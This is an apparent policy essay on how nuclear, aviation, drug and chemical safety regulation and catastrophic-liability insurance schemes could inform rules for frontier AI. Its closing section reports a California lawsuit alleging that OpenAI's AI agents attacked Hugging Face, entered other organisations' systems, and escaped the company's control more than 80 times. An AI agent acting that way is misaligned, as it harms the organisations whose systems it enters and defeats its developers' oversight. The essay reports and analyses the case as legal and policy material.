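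The cost of building reactors is easier to measure. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. A 2025 presidential order blamed regulation. POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) reports that the order contrasted the 133 reactors the government authorised between 1954 and 1978 with the two authorised since then that have entered service. The order told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its rules and decide on new reactors within 18 months.

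Regulation explains only some of the expense. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that over half of the increase in US costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. These may include some effects of regulation, such as paperwork and delays while builders wait for inspectors. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found much smaller increases in several other countries than in the US, and falling costs in South Korea. All these countries licensed their reactors, so licensing alone does not make costs rise sharply.

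Expensive reactors can also lead to deaths if people burn coal instead. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety estimated that pollution from a coal plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, which is a little more than a large reactor produces in a year. On that estimate, a rule that prevents one death a year at a reactor would cause more deaths than it prevented if it led the owner to build a coal plant instead.

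In July 2026 the NRC proposed dropping the principle that plants must keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", in favour of fixed dose limits. The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, who says the change makes the rules clearer without lowering safety. It also quotes Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who says workers and the public would receive higher doses to save the industry money.

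### Aviation

Aircraft makers and airlines wanted federal regulation in the 1920s because crashes were frightening away customers and investors. Congress responded with the Air Commerce Act of 1926. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people, and in 1958 Congress created the agency that is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

An aircraft manufacturer must show that each new design meets the FAA's standards to get a type certificate. It then needs approval for its production system, and every finished aircraft needs its own certificate. Failures that would probably destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable". In its guidance, the FAA interprets this as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour.

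The figure comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of these resulted from failures of the aircraft's systems, or one per ten million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible system failures that could cause such an accident, which left a limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each.

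No manufacturer could demonstrate this by flying, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead combine parts whose failure rates they can measure. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion. As with reactors, a hidden common cause can make this calculation wrong. A separate rule forbids designs in which any single failure could be catastrophic. Software has no comparable failure rate to measure, so regulators look at how the manufacturer developed it. The main standard, DO-178C, requires documentation and traceability throughout the software's life so that authorities can audit it (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*).

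The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything, and it has long authorised manufacturers' employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. Boeing's 737 MAX showed how this delegation can fail. The aircraft's MCAS system could push the nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development but did not fully revise its safety assessment. It assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a malfunction within seconds, so it classed the failure as less than catastrophic. If Boeing had classed it as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have barred the company from relying on one sensor.

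False sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. Later that year, an international panel of aviation authorities concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The panel also saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. Boeing has admitted that two of its pilots deceived the agency about the system.

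The FAA also had the power to ground the aircraft but used it late. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. It warned pilots but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came three months after the estimate. Congress responded in 2020 with a law that tightened control over the manufacturers' employees who act for the FAA and made manufacturers disclose more about safety-critical systems. Congress kept this delegation because the FAA would otherwise have had to hire a large part of the industry's engineers.

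Flying has nevertheless become very safe. Barnett and Reiser (2024), in *Airline Safety*, calculated that the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding fell from one in 350,000 in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, a period that includes both MAX crashes. Certification surely contributed, but so did better engines, radar, simulators and the investigation of almost every crash, and a worldwide trend does not show how much each one mattered.

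### Medicines

In 1937 an American company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, without testing whether it was safe. More than 100 people died, many of them children. No law required a safety test. Officials could seize the product only because its label called it an "elixir", a word that implied alcohol, but it contained none. The next year Congress required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. If the agency did not object within a set period, usually 60 days, the company could start selling the drug.

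The second law followed thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe. It never went on general sale in the United States because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better safety data under the 1938 law. Although the existing safety test had largely worked, Congress in 1962 also required companies to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug was effective, and to wait for FDA approval before selling it.

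The company runs the studies, and FDA staff review the results. Trials usually begin with 20 to 100 people to look for obvious harm and a suitable dose. They continue with up to several hundred patients and then with as many as 3,000, often comparing the drug with a placebo. A trial of 3,000 people has only a 26 per cent chance of including anyone with a side effect that affects one user in 10,000, so some dangers appear only after approval. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale for five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004. An FDA scientist and his colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

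Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that after the 1962 law the number of new drugs fell from about 41 a year in 1951–62 to about 16 a year in 1963–70. He used data from before the law to predict how many drugs the industry would have introduced without it, and attributed the whole shortfall to the law. He also found little sign that drugs introduced after the law were more effective than earlier ones. After allowing for the money patients no longer wasted on ineffective drugs, he put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 per cent tax on all prescriptions.

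An obvious objection to this method is that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and companies might have become more cautious after thalidomide whatever Congress did. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, compared the United States with Britain, which did not then require proof of effectiveness. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the British fall reflects every cause except the American law, the law roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug. This estimate is more believable than Peltzman's, but it is imperfect because Britain introduced its own safety reviews in the 1960s.

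There is also direct evidence that the older market included ineffective drugs. After 1962 the FDA, with help from the National Academy of Sciences, reviewed drugs it had allowed onto the market on evidence of safety alone. By 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Peltzman's method may have missed this because it inferred a drug's quality partly from whether doctors kept prescribing it, and doctors can be slow to notice that a drug does not work.

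In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, which paid for hundreds of extra reviewers, in return for meeting review deadlines. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that the FDA approved in this period and later withdrew led to the loss of at most 56,000. But *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. This suggests that hiring more reviewers helped but rushing them before deadlines did harm. The NRC has new 18-month deadlines and a shrinking staff, so the FDA's experience gives little reason to expect the same benefit.

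A single standard of proof also suits some drugs better than others. By convention, a trial should have at most a 2.5 per cent chance of making a useless drug look effective. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates that the best limit would be about 24 per cent for patients with pancreatic cancer, who have little to lose, and below 2.5 per cent for some milder diseases. Uniform standards have the same weakness in Shavell's model, which concerns companies rather than patients.

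### Chemicals

On 10 July 1976 a chemical plant near Seveso in northern Italy released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic by-product. Nobody died immediately, but about 200 people developed a severe skin disease. The authorities evacuated more than 700 people, and tens of thousands of animals died or were slaughtered. Local officials had not known that the plant could produce such a cloud. Two years earlier an explosion at Flixborough in England had killed 28 people. The European Community adopted the first Seveso Directive in 1982, and the current version, Seveso III, has applied since 2015.

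Unlike facilities in the other three industries, chemical sites do not need a special licence under the Seveso rules. Their duties depend on how much of each dangerous substance they hold. Holding less than 10 tonnes of chlorine creates no duties. From 10 tonnes, a site must notify the authorities and adopt a policy for preventing major accidents. From 25 tonnes, it must also write a safety report and an emergency plan, and the local authority prepares a plan for the surrounding area.

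A site can fall under the rules even if it holds less than the threshold quantity of every substance. The company divides the quantity of each substance by that substance's threshold and adds up the results for substances with the same type of hazard. For example, the lower thresholds are 10 tonnes for chlorine and 50 tonnes for ammonia, so a site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia scores 6/10 + 25/50 = 1.1. Because this is more than 1, the lower-tier rules apply.

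The law requires the operator to take "all necessary measures" to prevent major accidents and limit their effects. The operator argues that its site meets this requirement, and public inspectors examine that argument. They normally visit upper-tier sites every year and lower-tier sites every three years, unless the authority has a schedule based on each site's risk. If the precautions are seriously deficient, the authority must forbid the site to operate.

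Quantity is easy to measure, and the thresholds give companies a reason to store less, which directly reduces the danger. But quantity indicates only how bad an accident could be, not how likely it is. It can also mislead when the rules underestimate how dangerous a substance is, as they had with ammonium nitrate that failed to meet its specifications. EU legislators added stricter categories for it after an explosion at a fertiliser factory in Toulouse killed 31 people in 2001.

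EU governments report roughly 30 major accidents a year from about 12,000 sites covered by the Seveso Directive, or one for every 400 sites. It is hard to say whether the directive reduced this number, because Europe began collecting comparable reports only once it was in place.

### Which criteria the lawmakers relied on

The main concern in nuclear power and chemicals was harm to people living nearby. Drug laws and aircraft certification mostly protect customers. Patients and passengers could in theory refuse a dangerous product, but they cannot judge a drug's chemistry or an aircraft's software, so their choices put little pressure on sellers to make products safe. In its strict form, the criterion covers only harm to people outside the contract, so it would have excluded medicines and aviation.

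Lawmakers acted on the risk that a company couldn't pay for the harm it caused mainly in nuclear power. Kierans and colleagues note that Congress capped the industry's liability in 1957 at the insurance available, thereby admitting that an accident could cost more. Boeing could afford to compensate the families of the people who died in the MAX crashes, but this did not prevent the crashes. Drug law was influenced more by the risk that a company could escape responsibility than by the risk that it couldn't pay. In 1937 the government could prosecute the maker of Elixir Sulfanilamide only for a false label, and doctors took years to connect thalidomide with birth defects.

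Irreversible damage mattered everywhere. Deaths and birth defects are permanent, and dioxin can contaminate soil for decades.

The record is less reassuring on whether the state can tell safe from unsafe. Congress required adequate protection of the public from nuclear reactors in 1954, about two decades before anyone could calculate a reactor's risk. Controlled trials, by contrast, were already an established method when the 1962 drug law required companies to use them. A state can therefore license a technology whose risk it cannot yet measure, but it must then rely on cautious assumptions, and nobody can say how much safety those assumptions provide for the money they cost.

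Congress at first regulated medicines more lightly. A 1906 law banned false labels but did not require safety tests, and the deaths caused by Elixir Sulfanilamide showed that this was inadequate. Nuclear power had no such period of lighter regulation, because the state already controlled the technology when private companies entered the industry.

Regulators began weighing benefits against costs late, and only in part. In 1987 a federal appeals court struck down an NRC rule that let the agency consider costs when ordering changes to existing plants, as ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987) summarises. Under the resulting standard, the NRC must require whatever is needed for adequate protection, regardless of cost, but any further requirement must substantially increase safety and justify its cost. The FDA weighs a drug's medical benefits against its risks, but it does not consider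 whether a trial is worth its cost to the company.

### Whether economic loss justified the rules

None of the four regimes was created to protect the wider economy. The 1926 aviation law came closest, since it aimed to build public confidence in an industry, but a struggling airline business would not have caused a national recession. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) quotes the aims of the British regulators of medicines, aviation and nuclear power, which concern safety, consumers and public trust. In its list, only the Financial Conduct Authority aims to keep a whole system stable.

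US nuclear regulators have repeatedly considered economic loss. In 1980 their advisory committee raised the possible loss of farmland and water supplies but proposed no limit, because it had no sound basis for choosing one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) 1986 safety goals covered only health. After the Fukushima accident contaminated a large area of Japan, the NRC's staff reopened the subject. Borchardt (2012), in *Consideration of Economic Consequences Within the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Framework*, offered the commissioners three options: leave the rules alone, update the guidance on costs and benefits, or explore a new policy on damage to property outside the plant. In 2013 they chose the second, writing that "economic consequences should not be treated as equivalent in regulatory character" to adequate protection of public health and safety.

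This was more a choice than a legal necessity. According to slides from the NRC, the Atomic Energy Act gives the agency separate authority to "minimize danger" to property, which can include lost business revenue. The agency counts such losses when it decides whether an extra safety measure is worth its cost. It multiplies the reduction in accident frequency by the damage an accident would do. The Japanese government estimated in 2016 that Fukushima would cost about $200 billion. A measure that cut the annual probability of such an accident by 1 in 100,000 would avoid $2 million of expected damage a year, so property damage alone would justify spending only about that much a year.

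This method treats one loss of $200 billion as no worse than 200 separate losses of $1 billion, which is wrong for systemic risk. In 1980 the advisory committee suggested letting plants spend up to twice the expected economic damage avoided, partly because some damage was impossible to quantify.

The nuclear industry has sometimes set stricter targets than the government to protect its own investments. The US utilities' research institute proposed a core-damage frequency of one in 100,000 a year for new designs, a tenth of the NRC's benchmark, and called it an "investment protection goal". The NRC praised the target but refused to make it a requirement. An owner loses its plant if the core melts, so it has a strong reason to prevent a meltdown, but it has less reason to consider the harm an accident would do to other people's businesses.

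Several accidents have done economic damage well out of proportion to the deaths they caused. The 2005 explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in England, an upper-tier Seveso site, killed nobody but cost about £1 billion and disrupted fuel supplies to Heathrow airport. After an accident, Seveso III requires governments to notify the European Commission of consequences including property damage and interruptions to water, electricity or telephone services. But its quantity thresholds do not depend on how many other businesses rely on a site.

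The harm from a nuclear accident also spreads through lost confidence. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) cites an industry saying that "an accident anywhere is an accident everywhere" and notes that an accident with no deaths can still disrupt economic activity and energy prices. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan shut down all its reactors by May 2012, although the tsunami had not touched most of them. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimated that electricity prices rose as a result, people heated their homes less, and at least 1,280 died, more than died from the accident itself.

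Governments can therefore cause widespread economic damage by using the power to halt. The United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months. When Boeing stopped production in January 2020, the US Treasury secretary expected the stoppage to cut the country's economic growth that year by as much as half a percentage point. Even so, few people now think the FAA grounded the aircraft too soon. None of the four approval tests requires a regulator to consider in advance what would replace a product it might have to withdraw.

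Supporters of strong rules for frontier AI can cite these industries as precedents for licensing products that might kill people, but not for licensing on the ground of economic loss alone. This gives opponents only limited support, because the commissioners who declined in 2013 already had strict safety rules that prevented most economic damage as a side effect. In contrast, a failure of payment software might ruin many companies without injuring anyone, and no health rule would have prevented it.

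### What case histories can show

The four industries differ in too many ways for a simple comparison of their safety records to show which rules work best. Aviation is safer than chemical production by some measures, but it also has a few large manufacturers, decades of crash data and passengers who hear about crashes, all of which may contribute to its record. Governments also chose to regulate technologies that had already frightened people, and accidents sometimes become rarer after a bad year even if nobody acts.

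Comparisons within one industry are more informative because they hold many things constant. Examples are the studies of American and British drug research, of approvals just before and after a deadline, and of reactor costs in different countries. Their results concern particular rules, such as a requirement to prove effectiveness or a review deadline, and do not show whether advance regulation is beneficial in general.

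*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and argues that finding out why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is useful in itself. Finding out why the one-in-a-billion rule for aircraft would not work for AI is useful in the same way. The rule depends on parts with known failure rates and on failures that are independent of each other, and regulators already had to abandon it for ordinary software.

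The 737 MAX shows that a manufacturer cannot always be trusted to check its own work, even if it has expert staff, a valuable reputation and enough money to pay damages. But the FAA had delegated checks to manufacturers throughout the decades in which flying became very safe, and one case cannot show how often delegation fails or whether an agency that did all the checking itself would have caught the error.

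## Liability, insurance and state guarantees for catastrophic accidents

A licensed reactor can still melt down, so the US Congress also had to decide who would pay if one did. In the 1950s, electricity companies would not build reactors while a single accident might bankrupt them, and insurers would not cover the worst case. The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 capped the companies' liability and set up a source of money for victims. Several proposals for AI copy this arrangement.

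### The Price–Anderson system

A nuclear plant's owner must first buy as much liability insurance as is privately available, currently $500 million per site. A single pool of insurers provides all of it. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the premium averaged about $1.5 million per site in 2025.

If damage from a nuclear accident exceeds $500 million, the owners of all large US reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor plus a 5 per cent surcharge if that is not enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the total available at about $16.3 billion, based on the 95 reactors in the scheme. Owners pay their share of the excess only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor a year, so the full sum could take more than six years to arrive.

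Under the Price-Anderson Act, the US nuclear industry owes nothing above $16.3 billion for a single accident. Congress would decide whether to give victims more, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

In return for the cap on their liability, nuclear plant owners accept liability for the whole accident, even if a supplier caused it. After a severe release of radiation, they also give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence. People who live near a plant depend on this system because every ordinary US property policy excludes nuclear accidents.

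The biggest test so far was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Insurers paid about $71 million in all, well within the first layer of insurance, and no later US accident has cost more. The payments covered evacuated families' living expenses, lost wages and the settlement of a class action for economic loss.

Public money originally played a larger part. In 1957 private insurers offered only $60 million of cover, and the government promised to pay the next $500 million. Congress changed the law in 1975, and by 1982 the shared payments had replaced the government's cover for large reactors. Small reactors still have federal cover. A planned NuScale plant with six 77-megawatt reactors would need at most $74 million of insurance for all six, and the government would pay for further damage up to a total of $560 million.

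### Whether the cap is a subsidy

A reactor owner with unlimited liability would need far more insurance, and critics say the liability cap is a subsidy equal to the premiums it saves. The Congressional Research Service compares the cap with the damage from the Fukushima accident, which was more than $90 billion for the public. For a similar US accident, with releases from three reactors at one site, the cap would be $47.8 billion. Victims or taxpayers would bear the other $42 billion or more.

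Estimates of the subsidy vary widely. In *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, Dubin and Rothwell (1990) valued it at $22 million per reactor a year after Congress raised the cap in 1988. They used the premiums that insurers charged for the first $160 million of cover and the NRC's estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident, then fitted a curve to estimate the likely cost of accidents between these two levels. Grist quotes a federal estimate of about $30 million. The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* (2008) put the subsidy at only $600,000, using engineers' estimates of accident risk.

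Even the $600,000 figure is doubtful. The office assumed that a $500 billion accident would happen three times in every 100 million years, which gives an expected cost of $15,000 a year. For the expected cost to reach $600,000, the accident would have to happen about once in 830,000 years. The office warned against treating its estimate as precise. Its more robust finding is that a subsidy ten times as large, $6 million a year, would add only about 1 per cent to the cost of nuclear power.

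Supporters of the Price-Anderson Act argue that without it victims would have to sue a company that might be bankrupt, and might wait years for less money. In 2021, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) called the system effective and balanced. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021) reports that the agency still advised Congress to extend the Act for only ten years, mainly because new reactor designs were on the way. Congress extended it by 40 years, to 2065.

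The Price-Anderson Act does more to compensate for nuclear accidents than to prevent them. If a reactor caused $100 billion of damage, its owner would lose the plant but otherwise pay only $166 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of the total and the same amount as the owner of each of the other 94 reactors would pay. The economist Heyes concludes that the Act has largely removed individual owners' liability for damage outside the plant.

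Sharing the cost of accidents gives plant owners a reason to monitor one another. In a Substack essay, aashishreddy credits this incentive with helping to create the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which US plants inspect each other. But the industry founded the institute within months of the Three Mile Island accident, and fear of another accident may be enough to explain it. The essay also notes that nuclear insurers send their own engineers to inspect plants, as AI insurers might do with developers.

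### Rocket launches and terrorist attacks

Space launch companies also need a licence and insurance, but the amount of insurance depends on the "maximum probable loss" that the FAA calculates for the launch. For harm to the public, this is the largest loss with at least a one in ten million chance of happening, according to the eCFR.

Suppose a rocket has a one in 100,000 chance of causing $10 million of damage to houses, a one in five million chance of hitting a ship and causing $200 million of damage, and a one in 50 million chance of hitting a stadium and causing $3 billion of damage. The company must insure for $200 million, because the stadium accident is too unlikely to count towards the requirement. An FAA advisory committee has proposed a threshold of one in a million, which would also exclude the ship accident and reduce the required cover to $10 million.

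US space launch companies don't have to buy more than $500 million of insurance for claims by the public. If claims exceed the required insurance, the government may pay up to $1.5 billion more in 1989 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations*. The Government Accountability Office's *Commercial Space Launches* (2012) put this limit at about $2.7 billion after inflation. The launch company is liable for anything above that, so its total liability has no cap, unlike a reactor owner's.

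Under the law set out in PolicyRisk's *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements* (2026), the government's promise to pay claims above a launch company's insurance depends on Congress first approving the money, and it covers only death, injury and property damage or loss. According to GAO, no claim anywhere in the world had exceeded a launch company's private insurance by 2012, so the promise was still untested.

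Congress had two reasons to share the risk of launch accidents. Treaties make the United States liable for damage that its launches do in other countries, and the FAA's *CSLCA Section 102 Report to Congress* (2021) adds that the arrangement helps American companies compete abroad. AI developers could make the same argument about competition, but no comparable treaty covers AI. The loss calculation used for launches would also be hard to adapt to AI, because engineers can model where debris will fall, but nobody has a similar model of what an AI agent might do.

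Terrorism is closer to AI in this respect, because the chance of an attack depends on what people decide to do. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires them to offer it to businesses, and the government shares the largest losses. Under the current terms, described in the Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, the government contributes once losses across the industry pass $200 million in a year. Each insurer pays its own losses up to 20 per cent of its premiums in the relevant lines, and the government pays 80 per cent of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion of premiums and $700 million of losses would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, or $300 million in all. Neither insurers nor the government have to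 pay for the part of total losses above $100 billion.

Congress meant the federal guarantee for terrorism insurance to last three years, until private insurers could cover the risk alone. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* finds that terrorism cover became widely available but that there has been little progress towards a private replacement for the programme. GAO expects serious disruption to the insurance market if the programme ends. It expires in December 2027, and in June 2026 the House of Representatives voted to extend it to 2034 (InsureReinsure, *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034*, 2026). A temporary guarantee for AI might be just as hard to end.

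The US terrorism risk insurance programme would not cover most AI disasters, because it covers only acts meant to coerce the American public or influence the government. That rules out accidents and ordinary crime. The Treasury asked this year for comments on cyber losses, including on changes that would encourage businesses to buy cover for cyberterrorism, according to PolicyRisk's *Treasury's Annual Checkup on Terrorism Risk Insurance*.

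### When a court would make a developer pay

AI has no special liability system in the United States, so victims must rely on ordinary law, which usually requires them to prove that the developer was negligent. Following industry practice is not a complete defence. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs had one, but the court found the owner negligent because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. They argue that voluntary AI safety standards may already carry legal weight for the same reason, since a court could ask why a developer had ignored them.

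US courts apply strict liability, which does not depend on carelessness, to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with explosives. Many use a test that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1977. It has six factors:

- how likely the activity is to cause harm
- how serious the harm would be
- whether reasonable care could remove the danger
- how common the activity is
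- whether it suits the place where it happens
- whether its value to the community outweighs the danger

The institute's newer version, from 2010, has only two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everybody is careful, and it must not be in common use.

The best argument for applying strict liability to frontier AI development is that nobody knows how to make a highly capable model reliably safe, so care alone cannot remove the danger. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, makes this case in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts may resist it where the accident was preventable. In 1990 a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to a chemical leak from a railway car in Chicago, because careful maintenance would have prevented the leak.

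Whether AI is in common use is also debatable. Very few companies train frontier models, but the institute's commentary treats electricity transmission as common even if only one company does it, because the wires reach almost every building. A court could apply the same reasoning to AI. It might be more willing to find that testing a model with dangerous hacking skills is uncommon, just as blasting is uncommon even though everybody uses the roads it helps build.

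Strict liability of this kind would do little about systemic economic risk, because it covers physical harm, which a payment failure may not cause.

### Losses that victims cannot recover

Negligence claims face much the same barrier. In *Robins Dry Dock & Repair Co. v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a steamship's propeller, putting the ship out of service for two weeks. A company that had hired the ship sued for the loss of its use. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the dock had damaged the owner's property, and the hirer had lost only the benefit of its contract with the owner. Most US courts follow a similar rule on land, so someone who loses money through another's carelessness usually cannot recover it unless they were also injured or their own property was damaged.

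Suppose a developer carelessly releases a faulty update to a model that runs payments at 40 banks, and the payments stop for three days. The same model controls the cooling at a food warehouse.

| Victim | Loss | Likely recovery from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | $200 million in repairs and staff time | $50 million, because their contracts limit claims to a year's fees |
| Shops that cannot take payments | $3 billion in lost income | Nothing |
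| Shops' suppliers | $1 billion in lost orders | Nothing |
| Workers sent home | $500 million in wages | Nothing |
| Owner of the food | $10 million in spoiled stock | $10 million, for damage to property |

The developer pays $60 million for a $4.7 billion loss, or a little over 1 per cent. Unlike the $50 billion company in the earlier example, which cannot afford to pay for the $1 trillion of harm it causes, this developer may have plenty of money but does not owe the rest. Compulsory liability insurance would not help, because an insurer pays only what its customer legally owes and sets its premium accordingly. The shops could try to sue their banks instead, but their contracts with the banks may limit those claims too.

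There are good reasons for the rule. Without it, one careless act could lead to claims from half the country, and courts would have no obvious way to limit them. Businesses can also insure themselves against interruptions. Some of the losses are not losses to society, because customers who cannot pay at one shop will go to another, which gains the sales the first one lost.

That last reason is much weaker for systemic failures. If one bank's payments fail, shops that use other banks pick up the trade, but if payments fail at 40 banks at once, few shops are left to gain. The rule is therefore easier to justify for small outages than for ones that could damage the whole economy.

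Courts do make exceptions. They have long let fishermen sue over the pollution of waters the fishermen do not own. In 1985 New Jersey's highest court let an airline sue after a chemical leak at a nearby railway yard forced it to evacuate its terminal. But in 2019 the Supreme Court of California, where many frontier developers have their headquarters, rejected claims from businesses that lost customers when a huge gas leak drove thousands of people from their homes near Los Angeles.

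Legislators can let businesses claim lost profits even when the damaged property belongs to somebody else, as the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 does for spills that damage property or natural resources. After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, BP waived the Act's $75 million limit on damages and agreed to set aside $20 billion for claims. A similar law for AI would need some other way to decide who qualifies, because an outage leaves no polluted coast to help identify the victims.

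### Proposals for AI

Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) adapts the nuclear liability system to frontier AI. Developers would be strictly liable for events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Their liability would be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer, and capped at an amount insurers could cover. Developers would have to buy the insurance. Trout expects insurers to study the risks, monitor developers and lobby for stricter regulation, and presents the scheme as a supplement to regulation.

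In 1957, nuclear insurers had almost no record of accidents to learn from, so they offered a small amount of cover and increased it over the decades. This weakens the common objection that nobody can price insurance for catastrophic AI accidents. The aashishreddy essay argues that nuclear insurers had stable designs and past incidents to learn from, whereas AI models change quickly and have no record of catastrophes.

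The nuclear industry's pooling would be harder to copy. It spreads $15 billion of shared payments over 95 reactors. Five AI developers would have to pay $3 billion each to match it, and might need the money just when a flaw common to all their models had hit them all. Exclusive liability creates another problem for systemic risk, because a bank that relied on the same model as all its competitors would never have to pay for the harm its choice did to outsiders.

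Trout suggests in a companion paper that the state should insure the risks that private insurers will not cover, and charge developers a fee based on experts' estimates of the danger. This would answer the complaint about subsidies, since developers would pay for the guarantee, but the fees would depend on educated guesses about events that have never happened.

Weil's main proposal is for courts to charge developers for uninsurable risks when a smaller, similar accident happens. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $1 billion. It also has a one in ten chance of causing a similar accident that does $50 million of harm. If the smaller accident happens, the court adds $10 billion in punitive damages. Before release, the developer therefore expects to pay $1 billion in punitive damages (one tenth of $10 billion), which equals the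 expected harm from the catastrophe. The developer could never pay $10 trillion, but it can probably pay $10 billion.

This is an ingenious way round the problem of companies that cannot pay, but it depends on a smaller accident happening first and requires a court to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has not occurred. Existing law is also an obstacle. US courts usually award punitive damages only for reckless or malicious conduct, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said that they should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. In the example they are 200 times the compensation. The biggest obstacle is that punitive damages require a valid claim, which most victims of a minor payment outage would not have.

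A compensation fund could pay victims without a lawsuit against the developer. The United States finances one for vaccine injuries with a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. Legislators could finance an AI fund with a levy on developers and have it cover lost income. But a flat levy charges careful and careless developers the same amount, so it gives them no incentive to improve safety. Tran also questions using public money for such a fund, since vaccines clearly benefit the public and many AI products may not.

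### What insurers cover now

Insurers are selling some kinds of AI cover and withdrawing others. The reinsurer Munich Re has offered AI performance guarantees since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays legal claims if a model performs worse than expected, such as when a chatbot's accuracy drops sharply.

Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general business liability policies. The Financial Times had reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI claims. In the same report, an executive at the insurance broker Aon said insurers could bear a loss of $400 or $500 million at one company but could not afford an AI fault that caused 10,000 losses at once.

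AI developers appear to have little insurance for their size. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. Frequent, low-cost errors are becoming insurable first, while the correlated losses that matter most for the wider economy remain largely uninsured.

### California's case against OpenAI

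On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its AI agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about safety and letting agents enter other organisations' systems. He also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance because the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe tests. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times.

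OpenAI's spokesman told CBS News that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Pointing to other laboratories would not be a full defence to a negligence claim, as the tugboat case shows, but it may matter more when a court weighs the social value of the testing. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

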